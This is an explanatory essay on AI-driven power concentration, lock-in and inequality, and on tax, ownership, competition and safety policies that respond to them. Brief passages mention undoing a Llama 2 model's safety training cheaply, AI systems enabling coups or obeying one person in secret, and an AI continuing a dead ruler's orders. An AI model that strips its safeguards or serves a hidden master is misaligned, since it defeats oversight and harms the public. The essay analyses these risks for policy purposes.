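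Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture may not keep each other in check, because the same incentives to use AI affect all three, and using one to correct another can simply move the problem. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. This makes it more important to protect democracy, but it doesn't show that the payments would undermine democracy.

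Jedlička thinks a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than earlier groups were. Jedlička also expects countries to develop differently. For instance, the European Union's stronger protection of workers might soften the shock there.

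These examples make it seem unlikely that a society would stay passive, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, expect that a state with advanced AI might stop unrest before it had any effect.

The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them. Workers who organise while employers and governments depend on them may win lasting protection, but the same strike could achieve little after automation has replaced them.

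### How power could become locked in

Power is locked in when it is practically impossible to take away. Jedlička uses the term more loosely, for choices that become hard to reverse because people have spent money on them and built habits around them. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, for example, settled a dispute over the standard width of railway tracks. Changing such a standard is expensive but possible. Railways across the American South changed theirs over two days in 1886.

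A regime or a group of owners could keep power permanently only if it faced no rivals abroad, no opposition at home and no natural turnover at the top.

Foreign rivals can end a government's hold on power, as foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany in 1945. A government could escape this danger if its AI gave it a decisive military advantage over every other country. No government has such an advantage in 2026, and the United States and China compete intensely. But rivalry gives less protection against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that keep people in charge may fall behind those that rely on AI, in which case competition would push all countries toward relying on AI.

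Mass protests helped bring down East Germany's government in 1989, when its security forces did not crush them. AI surveillance and automated forces could together remove the threat of internal opposition, but no country has a security force that can operate without people.

Power and wealth can change hands when rulers age, die or quarrel over the succession, and when heirs waste fortunes. Spain, for example, held free elections in 1977, less than two years after its dictator, Francisco Franco, died. An AI system has no natural lifespan, so it could keep following a dead ruler's instructions, or managing a family's wealth, for as long as someone or something maintained it.

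Removing one or two of these threats would not be enough. Suppose each year a regime has a 2% chance of falling to a foreign rival, a 2% chance of falling to opponents at home and a 3% chance of ending through a failed succession. The table shows the regime's chance of surviving if these threats are independent and their yearly chances stay the same.

| Threats that remain | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
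| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 0.1% | Close to 0 |
| Opposition and succession | 0.6% | Close to 0 |
| Succession only | 5% | Close to 0 |
| Succession only, with the yearly chance reduced to 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

A regime with no rivals or opponents would still probably fall within a century if it couldn't solve the problem of succession. Even the regime in the last row would be more likely than not to fall within 1,000 years. Lock-in therefore requires much more than a large lead in wealth or technology. But the three threats are connected, so AI powerful enough to remove one might help remove the others.

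### Why concentration alone is not enough

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that concentrated power is not enough to show that people have been permanently disempowered. One also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail. These include replacing a system, challenging its decisions and changing the rules that govern it.

How much influence people have now is different from how likely they are to keep it or eventually regain it. A country under military occupation may have almost no say in its own government but a good chance of regaining it. A prosperous democracy could be in the opposite position if its elections still work but it is becoming dependent on AI systems that it will never be able to replace. The democracy would look safer in a survey of present conditions, although its people might be the ones who lose their influence permanently.

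Sienicki and Sienicki also explain why an assessment of existential risk should not look only at disasters. The total risk has two parts:

total risk = *P* × (1 − *Q*) + *R*

*P* is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids any permanent loss if one occurs, and *R* is the probability of permanent loss without such a catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment belongs in *R*. If *P* is 10%, *Q* is 80% and *R* is 3%, the total probability of permanent loss is 5%, but counting only catastrophes would give 2%. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate the real ones.

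By that standard, the evidence up to late 2026 does not show permanent disempowerment in the United States. Wealth concentration is at a record high, but voters still remove politicians from office, states pass AI laws, and courts make AI companies pay for breaking the law.

The standard is good for judging whether permanent loss has happened, but not for deciding when to act. Nobody can be sure the means of correction have failed for good until people have tried them without success, and by then it would be too late to protect those means.

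### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The best-known attempt to quantify these risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey that used the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds, so they can correct misunderstandings without deferring to the most famous expert.

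The survey recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The survey covered the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, but experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

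| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

For power centralisation under business as usual, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. This interval shows the uncertainty about the panel's average, and the range of individual answers would be wider. Inequality and unemployment also had an 11% chance of catastrophic harm with mitigations.

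The experts expected mitigations to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than half for competitive races, but by only about two fifths for power centralisation. One expert explained that those who develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it, which creates "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse". This resembles the way wealth and power reinforce each other. But Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

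The threshold for "catastrophic" was too low for these figures to be estimates of existential risk. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is about 0.2% of the $55 trillion that the top 1% of American households owned in early 2026. "Authoritarian lock-in" also qualified, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it may be much worse than the other outcomes at the same level. Readers can't tell from the answers whether an expert who gave power centralisation an 18% chance of catastrophe was thinking of a costly monopoly or a permanent dictatorship.

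The panel may also have been too pessimistic. Its members were specialists in AI risk without a proven forecasting record, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. Only 80 of the 272 claimed expertise in power centralisation. Even with mitigations, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions of catastrophe, including one with a threshold of 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

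## Policies against these effects, and their conflicts with measures against existential risk

No single policy addresses every way AI can increase inequality. A tax on capital can make up for lost wages, for example, but it won't make hiring software fairer. The table matches each problem to remedies that might reduce it.

| Problem | Possible remedies | What could defeat them |
| --- | --- | --- |
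| Income moves from workers to owners | Taxes on capital that pay for a basic income | Investors move abroad or save less |
| Wealth concentrates among a few owners | Shares for everyone, inheritance taxes | People sell their shares, or families avoid the tax |
| Some workers gain while others lose | Taxes on the winners' pay, wage support, retraining | AI learns the new jobs too |
| A few companies supply most AI | Competition law, public computing | Training costs outgrow public budgets |
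| Wealth buys political influence | Limits on political money, disclosure | Courts strike down the limits |
| Systems pursue biased objectives | Audits, a public say in the objectives | Owners refuse access |

### Why one firm's good conduct is not enough

Suppose ten competing firms can each save $2 million a year by replacing clerks with AI, and one spends half its savings on retraining the clerks. Its rivals can use the full $2 million to lower prices and take its customers. A law that makes all ten firms pay $1 million removes this disadvantage. Harms with structural causes therefore call for rules that bind every competitor.

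A company may also support a tax that it would not volunteer to pay alone. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said the company was willing to pay a 10% tax on AI tokens.

Existing US tax rules tend to encourage automation. An employer pays $3,825 in payroll tax (7.65%) on a clerk's $50,000 salary, but none on software that costs the same. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI paid no federal corporate income tax because they were not profitable.

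### Basic income and basic capital

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main proposals in a single economic model. In the model, production needs physical capital, including computers and robots, and instructions, which come from people or AI software. Transformative AI can do every economically valuable task better than people, so production no longer needs instructions from people.

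A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Because everyone gets the same amount, the payment alone does not change the income gaps between people, and the policy's effect on inequality depends mainly on which tax funds it. Universal basic capital instead gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, for instance through a public fund that owns shares in large firms.

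A tax on capital income and a public fund that owns capital can produce the same incomes. Suppose four people share a total income of 100. Each earns 2.5 in wages, and one of them also receives all 90 of the income from capital. If the government taxes capital income at 20% and shares the revenue equally, the incomes become 7, 7, 7 and 79, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.68 to 0.54. A public fund that owned a fifth of the capital and shared its income equally would have the same effect.

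Income from basic capital grows with the economy automatically, but a basic income can fall behind. A basic income of $12,000 a year is 20% of an average income of $60,000. If the payment stayed the same while average income grew by 10% a year, it would be only 3% of the average after 20 years. A government could tie a basic income to capital income, but Growiec and colleagues suspect that capital owners would lobby against this.

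Alaska's experience suggests that public ownership doesn't fully solve this problem. The state has paid residents an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. During a budget crisis in 2016, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Residents would have a stronger claim if each legally owned a share of the fund.

But people must not be able to sell such shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers that they could trade. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group came to own much of the country's industry.

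No country has permanently adopted a universal basic income. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have mostly found improvements in well-being and small effects on how much people work. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied Alaska's payments to residents and found no fall in overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. All these payments were small or temporary and went to people who could still find jobs, so the results are limited evidence about a world in which most people could not find work.

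### Why a token tax could fade

AI companies often charge by the token, so a tax on tokens is a fairly simple way to tax AI services. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2026 would charge major AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. Osmonbekov reports that these rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less and would rise as it rose above that. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

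A tax rate triggered by unemployment would not change when workers lose pay but stay employed. In Jackson and Kanik's model, AI puts no one out of work, but some workers move to worse jobs and lose almost half their pay.

Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax could reduce inequality more than a tax on capital in the short run, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. They expect the token tax to become nearly useless in the long run, because hardware owners would then receive nearly all the income. AI software is easy to copy, but each copy needs a computer or robot to run on, so hardware becomes the scarce input as software becomes abundant.

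The table shows this for an economy in which AI software gives all the instructions, assuming that software and hardware start with equal shares of income and have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

| Software relative to hardware | Software's share of income | Revenue from a 20% tax on software | Revenue from a 20% tax on hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| × 1 | 50% | 10% of output | 10% of output |
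| × 10 | 9% | 1.8% of output | 18.2% of output |
| × 100 | 1% | 0.2% of output | 19.8% of output |

The result holds only if software keeps growing faster than hardware. If they grew at the same rate, software's share would stay at 50% and the tax would keep its revenue. The model also separates software from hardware more cleanly than a real tax would. The price of a token includes the cost of the computer that produces it, so a token tax would fall partly on hardware and might raise revenue for longer than the model implies.

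Consumption taxes could also help during the transition. They don't discourage saving if the rate stays constant, but they take a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that AI could erode this tax base after it has eroded wages. If AI systems used most of the economy's output to build more AI, human consumption would be a small part of the total, and governments would have to tax the systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value the future.

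Well-paid workers may also have to contribute. In the earlier example based on Jackson and Kanik's model, restoring the replaceable workers' old pay would take 27% of the pay of the people who build AI, and sharing the economy's gains equally would take a third. If a monopolist supplied the AI, taxing its profits would not raise enough early in the transition, because they would still be growing more slowly than the workers' losses.

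### Whether a capital tax can work

If hardware eventually earns nearly all income, a tax on capital is the obvious remedy. Trammell and Patel argue that it would have to be global because investors can easily build their next factory or data centre elsewhere. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts of capital in two countries, and puts all new investment in one after the other raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about a decade, compared with at most a year if capital earns 100%.

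With full automation, investors would also no longer need to build where skilled workers live. They might even put machines in international waters or in space, outside any country's tax laws. Today other countries can punish a tax haven at little cost because its economy is small. If growth depended only on capital, a haven could attract enough of it to outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel offer only the "tenuous hope" that AI will help countries monitor each other and keep their promises.

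Albrecht objects that even a global tax could hurt workers, because people can avoid it by saving less. Suppose savers want a return of 4% after tax, capital loses 5% of its value each year, capital's share of income is 40%, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1. Without a tax, capital has to earn 9% a year. A 20% tax on the return after depreciation raises this to 10%, so in the long run the economy has 16% less capital and wages are 7% lower. For every 100 units of original output, workers lose 4.1 in wages and the tax raises 3.7, so they would be slightly worse off even if they got all the revenue.

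This objection is strongest while most people still live on wages. Capital also takes years to shrink, so workers could gain at first. After full automation, few wages would be left to lose, and the main drawback would be slower growth. If a tax reduced growth from 4% to 3% a year, the economy would be 38% smaller after 50 years. But a household that received 25% of the average income with the tax, instead of 5% without it, would still have about three times as much income as it would without the tax.

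Trammell and Patel also recommend taxing large inheritances. About half the money people leave behind is money they had saved for themselves, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than a yearly tax on capital would. Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of income, so taxing them could not raise enough to prevent extreme inequality.

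Taxes on wealth also face political obstacles. In November 2026 California voters rejected a one-time tax on billionaires, according to media projections reported in Digital Journal's *California billionaire tax defeated* (2026). Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Voters may be more willing to tax AI companies than their owners' fortunes, or support for taxing the companies may shrink once opponents campaign against it.

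### Public shares and windfall commitments

A government can also take shares in AI companies instead of taxing their profits. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that every AI company whose yearly sales exceed $200 million should hand over half its shares as a tax, payable only once. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the resulting fund could spend 5% of its value each year, and that Sanders expected initial dividends of about $1,000 per person.

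That estimate seems optimistic. Paying $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans from 5% of the fund would require shares worth $6.8 trillion, so the companies would have to be worth almost $14 trillion. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI's value at $850 billion. Half of OpenAI would support a yearly payment of about $60 per person. The fund could not sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and many AI companies make no profit.

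President Trump has also suggested giving the public a stake in AI companies, and in July OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At the same valuation, that stake would be worth a one-time sum of about $125 per American. Roll Call judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

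*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise to give away part of any enormous profits. In its example, a company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with $200 billion in profits would give $0.8 billion, and one with $2.4 trillion would give about $250 billion.

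Companies may find this promise easy to make while such profits seem remote, but they could abandon it as the profits approach. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the caps in 2025, long before anyone reached them, and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead. A contract that outsiders could enforce would be harder to abandon.

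### Competition, public computing and control over objectives

Competition law can stop a dominant company from using one market to control another. In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. Nobody seems to have measured whether the ruling increased competition in AI. Competition law can't remove the cost advantage of large developers. If competition makes AI cheaper, AI may also replace workers faster. In Jackson and Kanik's model, workers can still be better off if the government caps a monopolist's price at the competitive level and redistributes the larger gains.

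Public computing gives researchers and small firms access to computers they can't afford. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, and California's 2025 AI law set up a group to plan a public computing cluster. A federal task force had estimated that the full national resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about 7% of the cost of building a one-gigawatt data centre. Public computing on this scale could support independent audits and small specialised models, but not a public rival to the leading developers.

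The public could also have a say in what AI systems try to achieve, as Kasy recommends. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The model trained on the results was less biased in nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and about equally capable. This is one of the few measured results for any of these remedies. But Anthropic still controlled the model's objective, because it decided whether and how to use the public's answers.

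Under the Sanders bill, a fund would vote the public's shares in the leading AI companies and could block decisions that might cause widespread job losses. The president would appoint the fund's seven board members, with the Senate's approval, so the bill would also give the government much more power over these companies.

### How safety measures can concentrate power

Public ownership of AI companies can bring the aims of reducing inequality and preventing existential catastrophe into conflict. A government that held half the companies' shares in a public fund could stop a dangerous project, but if doing so reduced the companies' value by $100 billion, the fund would lose $50 billion. Voters who relied on its dividends might want the project to continue. A president who controlled both the board and the armed forces would also be in a better position to misuse AI.

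Licensing, which would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model, raises a similar problem. The best argument for it is that fines and lawsuits come too late if a model causes a catastrophe. Inspectors can also watch five developers more closely than 500. But if a licence costs $50 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it, while one with $100 million would spend half. Licensing would then protect the largest companies from new competitors. A government could also use it to punish companies owned by its opponents.

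Secrecy can keep criminals and hostile states from stealing a dangerous model, but it can also hide what the model can do and whose instructions it follows from everyone outside a small group. Davidson and colleagues identify exclusive access as one risk factor for a coup.

Competition policy can also conflict with safety. If a court broke up a leading developer, the new companies might race each other and spend less time on testing. Rivals that agreed to slow development might break competition law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Lawmakers could allow agreements limited to safety and have a regulator supervise them, but companies might still use the agreements to keep prices high.

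Despite these conflicts, neither aim can replace the other. Growiec and colleagues note that if AI systems took control of the economy, human incomes could fall to zero and redistribution would become irrelevant. But a safety regime that prevented this by giving one ruler permanent control could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions.

### The dispute over open-weight models

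The sharpest conflict is over open-weight models. Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. In 2023, Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. If a future model could help a few people create a pandemic, just one such group among its many users could cause one.

Supporters of open release reply that a closed model leaves its owner in control. The owner can raise the price, cut off a country or change the model's objective without telling anyone. Outsiders can also test an open model more thoroughly, as researchers did when they found bias against minority neighbourhoods in mortgage decisions. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should measure how much danger open models add beyond existing tools, such as search engines, and found that most studies had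 not done so. A ban in one country might achieve little if developers elsewhere kept releasing similar models.

The best policy depends heavily on how dangerous a model is. In an invented example, the yearly chance that someone uses AI to seize power is 10% divided by the number of organisations that have the most capable model. Each of these organisations also has a yearly chance of causing a catastrophe with the model, which is 0.1% if the model is very dangerous and 0.001% if it is less dangerous. Giving more organisations the model therefore lowers the risk that someone seizes power but raises the risk of a catastrophe.

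| Organisations with the model | Chance of a seizure of power | Chance of catastrophe, very dangerous model | Chance of catastrophe, less dangerous model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 63% | 1% |

Of these four options, sharing among ten organisations carries the lowest total risk for the very dangerous model, and sharing among 100 carries the lowest for the less dangerous one. A monopoly is not the safest option for either model in this example, but releasing the very dangerous model to everyone would be far worse.

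Trammell and Patel suggest that people whose work no longer matters could keep some political power if they were still able to cause damage. They hope this power would be enough to win people a say in how society is run, but not enough to cause a global collapse. It is hard to see how anyone could set that limit, because a virus, unlike a strike, can't be called off once it has been released. A society that relied on this kind of power to protect democracy would therefore accept a greater risk of catastrophe.

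Open release may also do less for economic equality than its supporters expect. If Growiec and colleagues are right that income will eventually go to the owners of hardware, giving away software won't much change who is rich. Restricting the most dangerous models would then do little harm to economic equality, provided that governments spread the income from hardware. The restrictions would still affect political power, because the few organisations with access could use the models against everyone else.

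### Compromises and measures that serve both aims

One compromise is to restrict only the most capable models. California's 2025 law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Such thresholds spare small developers, but they can miss a small model that is unusually good at something dangerous.

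A developer can also keep the weights private and let people use the model over the internet, where the developer can watch for misuse. This gives more people access but leaves the developer in control, so a regulator might require it to serve all lawful customers on equal terms. Or a developer could delay releasing the weights to give others time to prepare. For example, software companies could use the model to fix security flaws before attackers got the weights.

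Another approach is to remove dangerous knowledge before release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training and kept its other abilities. But it could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, and the experiment used fairly small models.

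Permits for computers and robots could both limit danger and fund redistribution. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Larsen and colleagues, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which countries cap the total production of both and confine AI-run industry to special zones. Companies would buy permits at auction and could trade them, and the auction revenue would fund a citizen's dividend. Companies would find the permit charge harder to avoid than an ordinary capital tax because they would pay it before building. But the richest companies could buy most of the permits, so the plan might need a limit on how many each could hold. It would also require the United States, China and other countries to inspect each other's industry, as would a global capital tax.

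Outside scrutiny of leading developers probably involves the least conflict between the two aims. Auditors with enough access can check whether a model helps people make weapons, secretly obeys one person or treats some groups unfairly, even if the developer doesn't publish the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release since 2024, and California's law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

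Scrutiny fails if a developer can choose its own auditors, hide its strongest internal models or block a critical report. Legislatures could fund auditors by charging all large developers, and give the auditors a legal right to see unreleased systems. They could also divide the work among several organisations, so that no single auditor or agency gained control of the most capable AI.
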